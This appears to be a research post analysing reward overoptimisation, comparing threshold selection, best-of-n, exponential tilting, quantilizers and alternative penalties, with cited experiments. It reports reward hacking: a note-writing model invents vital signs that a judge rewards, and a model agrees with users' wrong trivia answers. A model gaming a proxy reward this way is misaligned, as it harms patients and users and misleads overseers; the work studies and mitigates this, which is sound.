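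The overall error in the original construction is heavy-tailed, so the tilt doesn't exist. If V is standard normal instead and the rule for the error stays the same, the tilt exists for β below ½. Both schemes can still lower true reward without limit. At 4.605 nats, the threshold lowers it to −2.4 and the tilt to −1.6. The tilt does less harm because about 39% of its outputs still have positive true reward, while nearly everything that passes the threshold is a bad output with a large positive error.

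### What a high correlation guarantees

A theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw, cited in a comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, doesn't require the error to be independent of true reward. It bounds the gap between proxy and true reward using their correlation under the base policy and the new policy's chi-squared divergence from the base policy, which is the variance of the multiplier w.

A related bound on true reward shows how this works. Let c be the correlation of V and R in the base policy. Regressing V on R splits it into a part proportional to the score and a remainder with standard deviation σV·√(1 − c²). Selection can lower the average of the remainder by at most its standard deviation times that of w, so

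gain in V / σV ≥ c · (gain in R / σR) − √(1 − c²) · √χ²,

where σR is the standard deviation of the score and χ² is the chi-squared divergence.

Suppose the scores are normal and the divergence is 4.605 nats. Then √χ² is about 10 for the threshold and 100 for the tilt. For the threshold, the bound guarantees that true reward won't fall if the correlation c is at least 0.966. For the tilt, c must be at least 0.9995. These requirements cover the worst case over every possible dependence, so a lower correlation doesn't mean that true reward will fall. The comment also notes that limiting chi-squared divergence is restrictive because it prevents the policy from making any outcome exponentially more likely, so the limit is most useful when the base policy is already capable.

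### Heavy-tailed error on the worst outputs

For heavy-tailed error, Majka and El-Mhamdi find a case in which selection drives true reward to its lowest possible value. V is exponential with mean 1, so it is never negative. For an output with true reward v, the error exceeds x with probability

exp(−v · ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)),

for x above a minimum error η. The lower v is, the more likely a large error becomes. Averaged over all outputs, the error exceeds x with probability (η/x)^(b−1), which is a power law.

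They prove that, as the threshold t rises, expected true reward among the kept outputs approaches (η/t)^(b−1). For b above 2, expected error approaches t(b−1)/(b−2), which is proportional to the threshold. With b = 3 and η = 1, the error follows the same 1/x² law as in the earlier examples. Expected true reward then rises from 1 to about 1.8 when the threshold keeps the top 13% of outputs, but falls to 0.14 for the top 1% and below 0.003 for the top 0.25%. If the error had the same distribution but were independent of V, expected true reward would return to 1 as t rises.

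The paper concludes from the formula that true reward falls faster when the tail is lighter (larger b). This is correct at equal thresholds, but only because the same threshold keeps fewer outputs when the tail is lighter. The fraction of outputs kept also approaches (η/t)^(b−1), so under strong enough selection, expected true reward roughly equals that fraction whatever b is.

The tilt again needs a cap on the error. With b = 3, η = 1 and a cap of 1,000, a tilt of 4.605 nats puts nearly 40% of its probability on outputs with errors close to the cap. Those outputs have almost zero true reward, while the rest are close to the base policy's, so the average true reward is about 0.6, well above the threshold's 0.14. If we raise the cap and hold the divergence fixed, the tilt's true reward slowly returns to 1, because less probability on high-error outputs is enough to reach that divergence.

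The error share doesn't show this difference well. It is about 105% for the threshold and 100.1% for the tilt, because error rises far more than true reward falls under both schemes. When the error is this large, the change in true reward is worth reporting separately.

### Rare bad outputs that a judge overrates

Dandapanthula and colleagues give the most practical example. They study language models trained on the scores of an LLM judge, a second language model prompted to grade outputs. In their simplified setup, a good output has true reward 0, and the judge scores it correctly. Each of K bad outputs has true reward −1, but the judge gives it a positive score γ. Together, the bad outputs have probability ε under the base policy.

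The error is zero on the good output and 1 + γ on every bad one, so it depends entirely on true reward. Shifting probability towards bad outputs raises the average score by γ for every 1 + γ of added error, so the error share is 1 + 1/γ, or 200% when γ = 1.

Threshold conditioning and tilting can't differ here because there are only two score levels, so the total probability of bad outputs determines any policy that reweights outputs by score. An ordinary threshold can keep either everything or only the bad outputs. If it also keeps each good output with probability exp(−βγ), it becomes exactly the tilt of strength β. With ε = 1%, half of the selected outputs are bad under either scheme at a KL divergence of 1.61 nats.

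The two schemes give different results once the judge overrates some bad outputs more than others. In one set of the paper's simulations, four bad outputs have scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1.5 and a combined probability of 1%. If the four are equally likely and the divergence is 1.61 nats, 50% of the outputs selected by a randomised threshold are bad, compared with 42% for the tilt. The tilt uses some of its divergence to favour the output with a score of 8 over the other bad ones, which raises the judge's score without changing the true reward.

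### Why labels on ordinary outputs miss the problem

A developer might collect expert labels on the base policy's outputs and use them to correct the judge before training. In the simplified model, the judge's average error on those outputs is only ε(1 + γ). With ε = 1%, a sample of 100 labelled outputs has about a 37% chance of containing no bad outputs.

Finding one bad output may not be enough either. Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that a label corrects the judge only on the labelled output, so the developer has to find all K bad outputs. They prove that this takes roughly (K/ε) · log K labels when sampling from the base policy, and that every sampling method needs at least about K · log K. With ε = 1%, sampling from the base policy therefore takes about 100 times this minimum.

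Their alternative, envelope sampling, reaches the lower figure in this model, up to a constant factor. For each output, it finds the highest probability that tilting could give on any reward function within a certain distance of the judge's. It then samples outputs in proportion to those maximum probabilities. In practice, this means sampling from a model already trained on the judge and favouring outputs to which the trained model assigns low probability. The supporting theory assumes that true reward lies within the chosen distance, which developers usually can't verify.

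The paper tests this on clinical notes that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations. An 8-billion-parameter judge scored the notes for completeness. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented ones. In one transcript, the clinician said only that the vital signs looked "completely normal". The model's note listed a blood pressure of 120/80 and several other made-up readings, and the judge gave it full marks.

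For each sampling method, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the judge's scoring rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. The researchers then trained the note-writing model on the new judge's preferences and had GPT-5.6 Terra grade the results in place of physicians. These are the averages over three runs after 128 training updates:

| Model | Reference quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Original judge's score (0 to 1) |
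|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| Trained after labelling base-policy notes | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

The two trained models differ in quality by 0.095, with a 95% interval from 0.049 to 0.150. After 32 updates they were about equal, at 0.663 and 0.659, so the weakness in the first rubric became visible only with more optimisation. The model with the highest score from the original judge had the lowest quality according to the reference.

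The second experiment computes the tilt exactly, so training noise can't affect the result. A 27-billion-parameter model chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to trivia questions after the user had suggested the incorrect one. The judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before selection. Tilting on the uncorrected judge raised the error rate to 6.4% at β = 1, 12.6% at β = 2, 37.7% at β = 4 and 89.5% at β = 8. Since each question has only two possible answers, a randomised threshold with the same divergence on each question would give the same error rates.

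At β = 4, correcting the judge with 256 labels drawn from the base policy reduced the error rate only to 33.5%, because about 97% of the labels fell on correct answers. The same number of envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling all 116 answers to the 58 questions took about 450 envelope samples on average, compared with more than 14,000 from the base policy.

A simpler option is to label outputs from the model trained on the uncorrected judge, without favouring unlikely ones. In the trivia experiment, this reduced the error rate to 4.8% with 256 labels. For clinical notes, it worked at least as well as envelope sampling: after 64 updates, quality was 0.680 compared with 0.666. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore seems to come from labelling the outputs that optimisation favours. This method can fail when the judge underrates good, ordinary outputs, because the trained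 model rarely produces them for labelling and the mistake goes uncorrected.

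## Which scheme is more exposed when the score breaks down at the top

Suppose a reward model's score tracks true reward up to some level s but not above it. Labels on ordinary outputs will hardly show this, because ordinary outputs rarely score that high. But a developer can calculate from the scores alone how much of each scheme's output would lie above s, and so how much depends on the reward model being accurate above s.

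### How much of the output lies above a given score

In the earlier Gaussian example, the score is standard normal and the threshold keeps the top 1% of outputs, those above 2.33. At the same KL divergence of 4.605 nats, the tilt has β = 3.03 and its scores average 3.03.

| Level s | Base policy above s | Tilt above s | Threshold above s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 76% | 100% |
| 2.45 | 0.7% | 72% | 71% |
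| 3.04 | 0.12% | 50% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 17% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.5% | 0.003% |

The threshold is more exposed if the score breaks down just above the cut-off, and the tilt is more exposed if it breaks down further out. The two schemes have equal shares of their output above a score of about 2.45. For any continuous distribution of scores, these shares cross exactly once, between the cut-off and the tilt's expected score. All of the threshold's output lies above the cut-off, but only part of the tilt's does. Above the tilt's expected score, the tilt gives every output a larger multiplier than the threshold does, so it has more output there.

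Manheim and Garrabrant model a change in regime by setting the goal equal to the metric plus a constant that changes above a certain level. If the constant drops, the expected loss is the size of the drop times the share of output above that level. For a 2-point drop at a score of 4, the tilt loses 0.33 and the threshold loses 0.006. If the drop is at 2.33 instead, the tilt loses 1.5 and the threshold loses the full 2. The tilt starts with an expected score 0.37 higher than the threshold's, so if the score is otherwise accurate, the tilt still comes out slightly ahead after a 2-point drop at 4, but well behind after a 5-point drop there.

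A practical advantage of the threshold is that a developer can check most of the region it uses. Among 10,000 base-policy outputs, about 100 score above the cut-off, about 12 score above 3.04, and usually none score above 4. Labelling those 100 would show whether the threshold's outputs are any good. The tilt would draw half its outputs from above 3.04, where there would be only about a dozen labelled examples, and a sixth from above 4, where there would usually be none.

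### Separating the regressional and extremal parts

Draw a straight line through the expected error m(r) at ordinary scores, and let d(r) be the gap between m(r) and that line:

m(r) = a + b·r + d(r).

Putting this into the covariance formula for the error share gives

error share = b + Cov(d(R), w(R)) / Cov(R, w(R)),

where w is the scheme's multiplier. The slope b is the regressional part. It is the same for both schemes at every strength of selection. The remaining term is the extremal part, which depends on how much each scheme favours scores where m departs from the line, so all of the difference between the schemes comes from it.

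For example, suppose that at ordinary scores 20% of each extra point is error, and that outputs scoring above some level are worth no more than average. The table again uses a standard normal score and 4.605 nats.

| Score breaks down above | Error share, tilt | Error share, threshold | Gain in true reward, tilt | Gain in true reward, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 88% | 99% | 0.35 | 0.02 |
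| 3 | 72% | 33% | 0.86 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 40% | 20% | 1.82 | 2.12 |
| Never | 20% | 20% | 2.43 | 2.13 |

If the score breaks down at 3, the tilt's 72% error share consists of 20 points of regressional error and 52 points of extremal error. The threshold has the same 20 points of regressional error but only 13 points of extremal error. For breaks above the cut-off, the threshold has the larger error share only when the break is within about 0.07 of the cut-off. The tilt gives more true reward if the break is between the cut-off and about 2.41, or above about 4.47, where the tilt's higher score outweighs the damage from the break.

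A reward model can also go wrong gradually, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's other extremal case, where the terms a simple formula leaves out grow large at the extremes. If the score r is normally distributed and the expected error at r includes a small term a·r², that term adds a·β to the tilt's error share and a·t to the threshold's. With a = 0.05, that is 15 percentage points for the tilt and 12 for the threshold. This agrees with the convexity rule, and the difference is much smaller than for most of the sudden breaks in the table.

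A developer who suspects that the score breaks down above 3 could keep the 1% of outputs that score between 2.28 and 3. With a break at 3, the gain in true reward would be 2.03, compared with 1.78 from keeping the top 1%. If there were no break, excluding the highest scores would lower the gain by only about 0.1. This seems worthwhile for anyone with a reasonable guess about where the score fails. Without such a guess, the cut could just as easily discard the best outputs and keep the bad ones.

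### The limit on harm under a threshold

Threshold conditioning also comes with a guarantee that needs no knowledge of where the score fails. Let c be any harm that is never negative, such as the expected number of dangerous errors in an answer. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so

average harm after selection ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the base policy.

This is the main argument for quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility, so it applies threshold conditioning to actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as following the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

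The post adds that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with this limit on harm. If the limit holds for every possible harm, it must hold for a harm that only one output causes, so no output can become more than 1/q times as likely. Under that restriction, we get the highest expected score by making the highest-scoring outputs 1/q times as likely until they account for all the probability, which is what a threshold does.

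Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q, because its multiplier never exceeds n. At equal KL divergence, the guarantee is weaker by a factor of about e, or 2.7. In the running example, best-of-n reaches 4.605 nats at n = 271, so its multiplier is limited to 271, compared with 100 for the threshold.

The threshold raises an output's probability by at most a factor of 100, but the tilt has no upper limit when the score is normally distributed. It multiplies the probability by about 1,900 at a score of 4 and about 810,000 at a score of 6. The KL budget limits the tilt only loosely. If harmful outputs have a base probability of one in a million, a policy with a divergence of 4.605 nats can raise them to 38% of its output, while the threshold can raise them to at most 0.01%. The KL budget alone would guarantee that harmful outputs stay below 1% only if their base probability were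 no more than about 10⁻²⁰².

If all scores lie within a range of width L, the tilt's multiplier is at most exp(βL). For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 8, that is about 3,000. The true maximum can be far lower when many outputs score near the top, because they make the normalizing constant Z large.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers an agent that explores, then picks at random among the states with observed reward of at least δ. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and a fraction c of the states are corrupt, so they can show a high reward and be worth nothing. If at least a fraction 1 − δ of states pass, the average true reward is at least

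δ · (1 − c/(1 − δ)).

A higher δ raises the value of the good states but leaves fewer of them to dilute the corrupt ones. The best choice is δ = 1 − √c, which guarantees a value of (1 − √c)². With 0.1% of states corrupt, the agent should keep about the top 3.2% and will fall short of the maximum by at most about 0.06. According to the paper, choosing at random would not help if corruption struck states at random, but it does help because corrupt states are often the ones that a maximising agent prefers.

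Suppose honest rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and every corrupt state shows a reward of 1. Corrupt states then make up 3.2% of the states selected by the threshold and 7.9% of those selected by a tilt with the same KL divergence. The tilt needs a β of about 86, which makes the general limit exp(βL) about 10³⁷, too large to be useful. In fact, the tilt multiplies a state's probability by at most 79, because so many honest states also score near 1. For other score distributions, a developer can get similar protection by replacing each score with its percentile before tilting. The tilt's largest multiplier is then about 2.7 times the threshold's at equal KL divergence, which is close to the ratio for best-of-n.

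### Where the guarantee is weak

Under strong selection, 1/q is large. If 1% of base-policy outputs are harmful, keeping the top 1% could leave only harmful ones, and the guarantee would still hold. This happened in the rare-exploit example when the kept fraction fell to the probability of an exploit. The guarantee is useful only while q is well above the base rate of harm, so a developer has to estimate or bound that rate.

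The base policy may also be a poor standard of safety. A language model trained on internet text may already give dangerous medical advice fairly often, and raters may like how confident it sounds. MIRI similarly warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If the base policy's outputs do 10 units of good and 10 of harm on average, selecting the top 1% could multiply the harm by 100 without increasing the good, so a policy that broke even could become very harmful.

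MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an AI agent takes 20 steps and picks each from its top 10%, each step is at most 10 times as likely as it would be without the selection, but the whole sequence can be 10²⁰ times as likely. The factor of 10 still applies to the total harm when harm adds up over steps, but not when it comes from a combination of steps, such as several edits to a program that are harmless individually but together create a security hole.

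### Penalising large multipliers

A developer who wants a higher score than a threshold gives, with less exposure to reward-model error than a tilt, can change the penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimisation, and replaces it with one based on chi-squared divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the multiplier over selected outputs, while the chi-squared penalty grows with the average of the multiplier itself, so it penalises making a rare output very common far more heavily than KL does.

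The optimal policy under the chi-squared penalty is the same as the one described earlier for Rényi divergence of order 2. Its multiplier is zero below some level and increases linearly above it. The table compares this linear rule with the other schemes at 4.605 nats, again for a standard normal score.

| Scheme | Expected score | Output above 4 | Multiplier at 4 | Multiplier at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
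| Threshold, top 1% | 2.7 | 0.3% | 100 | 100 |
| Best-of-n, n = 271 | 2.8 | 0.9% | 269 | 271 |
| Linear | 2.8 | 1.3% | about 350 | about 740 |
| Tilt | 3.0 | 17% | about 1,900 | about 810,000 |

The linear rule keeps about half of the tilt's lead over the threshold in expected score and avoids most of the tilt's exposure to scores above 4.

Which rule is best in the worst case depends on what the developer knows about the error on base-policy outputs:

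- If only its average size k is known, the worst case puts all of it on the outputs with the largest multiplier, and true reward falls short of the score by k times that multiplier. A threshold gives the highest guaranteed true reward.
- If the mean squared error ε² is known, the shortfall is at most ε times the square root of the base-policy average of w². The linear rule is best.
- If the average of exp(sX) is known to be at most A, the shortfall is at most (KL + log A)/s. The exponential tilt with β = s is best.

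The tilt is therefore reasonable when developers know the average of exp(sX), but they rarely do. At s = 3, an error of 6 points on one output in a million contributes about 66 to that average, and a sample of a few thousand labelled outputs would almost certainly miss it. Average and mean squared errors are easier to estimate, although rare large errors can distort them too.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* turns the linear rule into a sampling method and bounds how far its true reward can fall below that of a comparison policy, which can be any policy we want to match. Let C be the comparison policy's average multiplier over its own outputs. No method can guarantee a shortfall below about ε√C. The linear rule achieves this up to a constant factor, but a tilt can fail to do so at every strength. The bound for best-of-n has one term that shrinks as n grows, because good outputs become more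 likely to appear among the draws, and an error term that grows like ε√n. Even with the best n, its guaranteed shortfall scales with ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants, that is 0.046, compared with 0.01 for the linear rule. Best-of-n matches the linear rule's dependence on ε when no output is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the base policy.

In the experiments, the linear rule helped mainly when the reward model was poor. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n with 8,192 draws lowered the accuracy of a small model, Phi-3-Mini, on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) by 5.6% relative to no selection, while the linear rule raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the linear rule by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the linear rule, because the researchers tuned its penalty but fixed the number of draws for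 best-of-n. They also expected little difference between the two methods on tasks with right and wrong answers, where best-of-n is close to optimal in theory.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* applies the same idea to training. It changes one line of direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so that the loss combines the chi-squared and KL penalties. The guarantee then depends on how well the training data cover the policy we want to match. Guarantees for methods that use only a KL penalty typically have a much stronger requirement, that the data cover every policy the training might reach.

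### Choosing the rule from the shape of the scores

To choose between an exponential and a linear rule for each prompt, the Best-of-Tails method of Hsu and colleagues draws N outputs, scales their scores to lie between 0 and 1, and estimates a number κ from the √N highest scores. The underlying model is that a fraction u^(1/κ) of outputs score within u of the maximum. The method then sets

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

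where κ₀ is the median of κ across prompts. When κ is small, α is close to 1 and the rule is nearly exponential. When κ is large, α is close to 2 and the rule is nearly linear.

The paper calls the tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many outputs score near the maximum, not that the tail follows a power law. With κ = 5, about 40% of outputs score within 0.01 of the maximum. With κ = 0.2, which the paper calls a light tail, about one output in 10 billion does.

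If a score has rare, huge errors, the method could pick an almost exponential rule, which is the one most exposed to them. For example, suppose a score follows the 1/x² power law with a cap of 1,000, and we divide it by 1,000. Among 1,024 draws, nearly all the scores are close to 0 and very few are near 1, so the estimate of κ is only about 0.005. With κ₀ = 0.1, a value the paper uses in one illustration, α is about 1.05, which makes the rule almost exponential.

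In the Best-of-Tails experiments on maths, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, best-of-n and its soft version tended to improve and then get worse as N rose to 1,024. The linear rule levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher maximum performance than the linear rule, without the later decline. The theory compares upper bounds on the loss of each rule, so it doesn't prove that one rule is better on a given prompt. According to the paper, the estimate of κ is also noisy with fewer than 50 draws and can go wrong when the scores have several peaks. A rare exploit with a large bonus produces such an extra peak.

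### Marking down unusual outputs

All these rules use only the score, so they can't change the mix of good and overrated outputs at any score. If most outputs that score 5 are exploits, a score-only rule can only avoid that level or accept the exploits. Separating the good outputs from the exploits requires another signal.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize outputs whose reward-model features are unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary outputs from the base policy. The network predicts poorly on outputs unlike those, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the score before running best-of-n. Training needs prompts but no human labels, and scoring each output takes roughly one extra evaluation of similar size to the reward model's.

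The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a predictor trained only on GSM8K, and up to 512 draws per question. The table gives accuracy at the best number of draws, then at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

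Subtracting the penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical output worked best. That is good evidence that the penalty detects something useful, but it also means the reward model was making selection worse on those tasks, so the results there are weak evidence of how well the method works with a good reward model.

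Part of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution that ignored the required answer format first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On a different question, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format up from 976th to first. The penalty would probably miss an exploit that looks like an ordinary output. Results also depend on the predictor's target and size. Predicting the features of a randomly initialised network, as earlier work on exploration did, left accuracy at 512 draws no higher than 74.9% on GSM8K. Larger predictors did slightly worse than small ones because they also learned to predict unusual outputs well.

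Yu and colleagues consider the linear rule too conservative because it limits the multiplier of every high-scoring output, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong. Their penalty can spare a high-scoring answer if it is familiar. But for a given mean squared error on base-policy outputs, the linear rule's guarantee holds wherever the errors occur, while the theory for the penalty covers only a simplified linear setting.

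Other language models can supply the extra signal too. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) takes a weighted sum of the reward model's score and the log probabilities that several language models give to an output, and fits the weights on a small set of questions with known answers. The reward model's weight can become negative if it tends to score worse answers higher. The extra models help less when they make the same mistakes. In the paper's simplified case with two possible answers, four models that are each right about 84% of the time would together be right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of such models would reach only about 92%.

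## What measurements on language models show

Which scheme selects more error depends on how m(r) behaves at high scores, which has to be measured for a real reward model. The main experiments use a second, usually larger reward model in place of true reward. None of them reports the error share for both threshold conditioning and exponential tilting at the same KL divergence, but some come close, and two produced the data needed to calculate it.

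### The first measured curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 90,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, which stood in for human raters. They then used each proxy's score to select a 1.2-billion-parameter language model's answers to a broad range of instructions, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning. The average gold score rose and then fell under both methods as selection strengthened.

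Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

- best-of-n: gain in gold score = d · (α − β_fit · d)
- reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d · (α − β_fit · log d)

Here α and β_fit are fitted constants that differ between methods, and β_fit is unrelated to tilt strength. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Under this formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β_fit) and returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more gently, returning to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

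Gao and colleagues interpret α as showing the regressional loss and β_fit as mostly extremal. The connection to the error share is simple if the proxy score rises in proportion to d, with slope p. For best-of-n,

error share = 1 − α/p + (β_fit/p) · d.

The part without d is the same at every selection strength, as the regressional identity implies, and the rest grows as selection gets stronger. At the peak of the gold score the share is 1 − α/(2p), so if α is no larger than p, at least half of the gain in score is error. This is a rough guide, because the measured proxy scores curved slightly and a straight line fitted them poorly.

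These experiments give stronger evidence that the loss has two parts than for what causes each part. The gold score rises and then falls under best-of-n, so m(r) can't be a straight line. Rare exploits, error that depends on true reward, and a sudden break at high scores could each make it curve, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, as Gao and colleagues point out, so its α can't be an initial slope.

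Larger reward models had a smaller β_fit, while a single α fitted the reinforcement learning curves for every size. So at least in those runs, a larger reward model mainly reduced the part of the loss that grows with selection. The size of the language model mattered much less. The 6-billion-parameter model had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores as the 1.2-billion-parameter model, and its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

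These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts are much messier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Between the two, the proxy score rose by 0.66 and the error by 1.48. Yet best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes that the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. (The gold model's taste in riddles is evidently not perfect either.)

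### Why a policy trained with PPO is not a tilt

The exponentially tilted policy is the optimum of an objective with a KL penalty towards the base policy. Gao and colleagues set that penalty to zero in all but one set of their reinforcement learning runs. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the top-scoring answers, and the measured policies are points on the way there, so the reinforcement learning curve is not a measurement of exponential tilting.

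PPO implicitly penalises moving away from a recent version of the policy. If each update exactly maximised the expected score minus a penalty on KL divergence from the previous policy, it would multiply every output's probability by a factor proportional to exp(ηR), where η is the step size. A series of such updates would exponentially tilt the base policy, with β equal to the sum of the step sizes. Real updates only approximate this. They rely on a sample of outputs, and they change weights that all outputs share, so making one answer more likely also shifts probability among answers with equal scores, which adds KL divergence.

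An exact tilt would need no more divergence than best-of-n to reach a given proxy score, but PPO needed far more. PPO and best-of-n look more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, but PPO still started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and then reached a higher peak gold score.

The runs with an explicit KL penalty are the most relevant to tilting. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, as we'd expect if it brought the policy closer to the tilt, but it did not measurably improve the gold score. The extra proxy score was therefore almost all error. This is only weak evidence that moving towards the tilt raises the share of the reward that is error, since Gao and colleagues warn that the result could depend on training settings.

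### Best-of-n and tilting on the same responses

Aouad and colleagues avoid the problem of imperfect training by computing the tilt directly. They generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts with a 4-billion-parameter language model, then scored every response with the gold model and the proxies. This let them apply best-of-n and exponential tilting to the same responses and calculate the tilt's KL divergence exactly on each prompt's pool.

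In symbols, their scaling law for the highest achievable gain in true reward is roughly

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The K part is the σ√(2K) bound given earlier. The M part comes from a simplified model in which responses have independent, normally distributed true rewards. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and carry no information about any others, so the most they can support is picking the best of about 2M normal draws. The expected maximum of that many draws grows like √(log M).

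To test the dependence on M, they trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each model, they tried many selection strengths and kept the highest average gold gain. They then fitted a straight line in √(log M) to these peaks. The table gives the R² of each fit. In the rows with noisy labels, about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preference.

| Proxy parameters | Labels | Best-of-n | Exponential tilting |
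|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The fits are good, but for the smallest proxy they don't show that the square root is better than a straight line in log M. The straight line reached 0.990 for best-of-n with exact labels and fit slightly better than √(log M) with noisy labels. The paired tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The two shapes are hard to tell apart because √(log M) rises by only 40% over this range of M.

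Similar values of R² also don't show that the two methods performed equally well. Each fit has its own slope and intercept, so one method could have a higher peak at every M. The peaks also don't show the KL divergence at which each method reached them, how high its proxy score was, or how fast true reward fell afterwards. Aouad and colleagues plot gold and proxy scores over the full range of strengths for best-of-n, but only peaks for tilting, so their results don't show the two methods' gold scores at equal KL divergence. The study also didn't test threshold conditioning.

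The theory doesn't fill this gap, because the proof that the law is achievable uses the expected true reward given all the comparison data as its proxy. Such a proxy has zero expected error at every score, so the error share is zero under any scheme. The law describes how much true reward a given amount of data can support when used perfectly, which explains why the predicted reward levels off and never falls. Real reward models can score some outputs too high, and selecting for high scores can favor those outputs.

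### When true reward rises and then falls

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n, soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. The formulas in one of their examples are simple enough to add a threshold to the comparison. The proxy reward is the score's percentile u, from 0 to 1, and the true reward is u¹²(1 − u), scaled to a maximum of 1. True reward is close to zero for most outputs, peaks at the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the 100th.

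The table compares average true reward at equal KL divergence. The tilt here acts on the percentile, as in the paper's analysis. Best-of-Poisson nearly matches this tilt.

| n | KL (nats) | Best-of-n | Threshold | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 19 | 2.00 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 156 | 4.06 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

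The tilt has a smaller error share than the threshold at 0.43 nats and a larger one in the rows below. At 0.43 nats the threshold keeps 65% of outputs, most of them poor, while the tilt gives more weight to the good ones near the top. At 2 nats the threshold keeps the top 14%, which is almost exactly the good region, while the tilt puts too much weight on the top few percentiles. Best-of-n behaves much more like the tilt than the threshold, so results for best-of-n may be a poor guide to thresholds when a score fails only at the very top.

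Khalaf and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment on language-model outputs. In the first, they took 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and made the proxy agree with true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal covered only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned temperature did about 10% better than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. With 50 draws, ordinary best-of-n selects a summary from the reversed region 92% of the time, because that is the probability that at least one draw comes from the top 5%.

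In the second, they trained proxy reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either no label noise or 25% of labels flipped. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. True reward often rose and then fell as n grew, especially with noisy labels and less training data. In some runs it fell from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all. In others it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n. Where true reward peaked, tuned soft best-of-n reached about the same maximum and then stayed nearly level.

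Their Theorem 1 states that, for any bounded true reward, average true reward under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. This is false in general. The proof uses a result about how often the average of a fixed function can change sign as selection strengthens, but applies it to a function that itself changes with n. For a counterexample, let the true reward at percentile u be

½ + ½ cos(log(−log u)).

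This always lies between 0 and 1. Its average under best-of-n is about ½ + 0.26 · cos(log n + 0.30). The average falls from 0.75 at n = 1 to 0.24 at n = 17, rises to 0.76 at about n = 400, falls to 0.24 again at about n = 9,200, and keeps oscillating this way as n grows.

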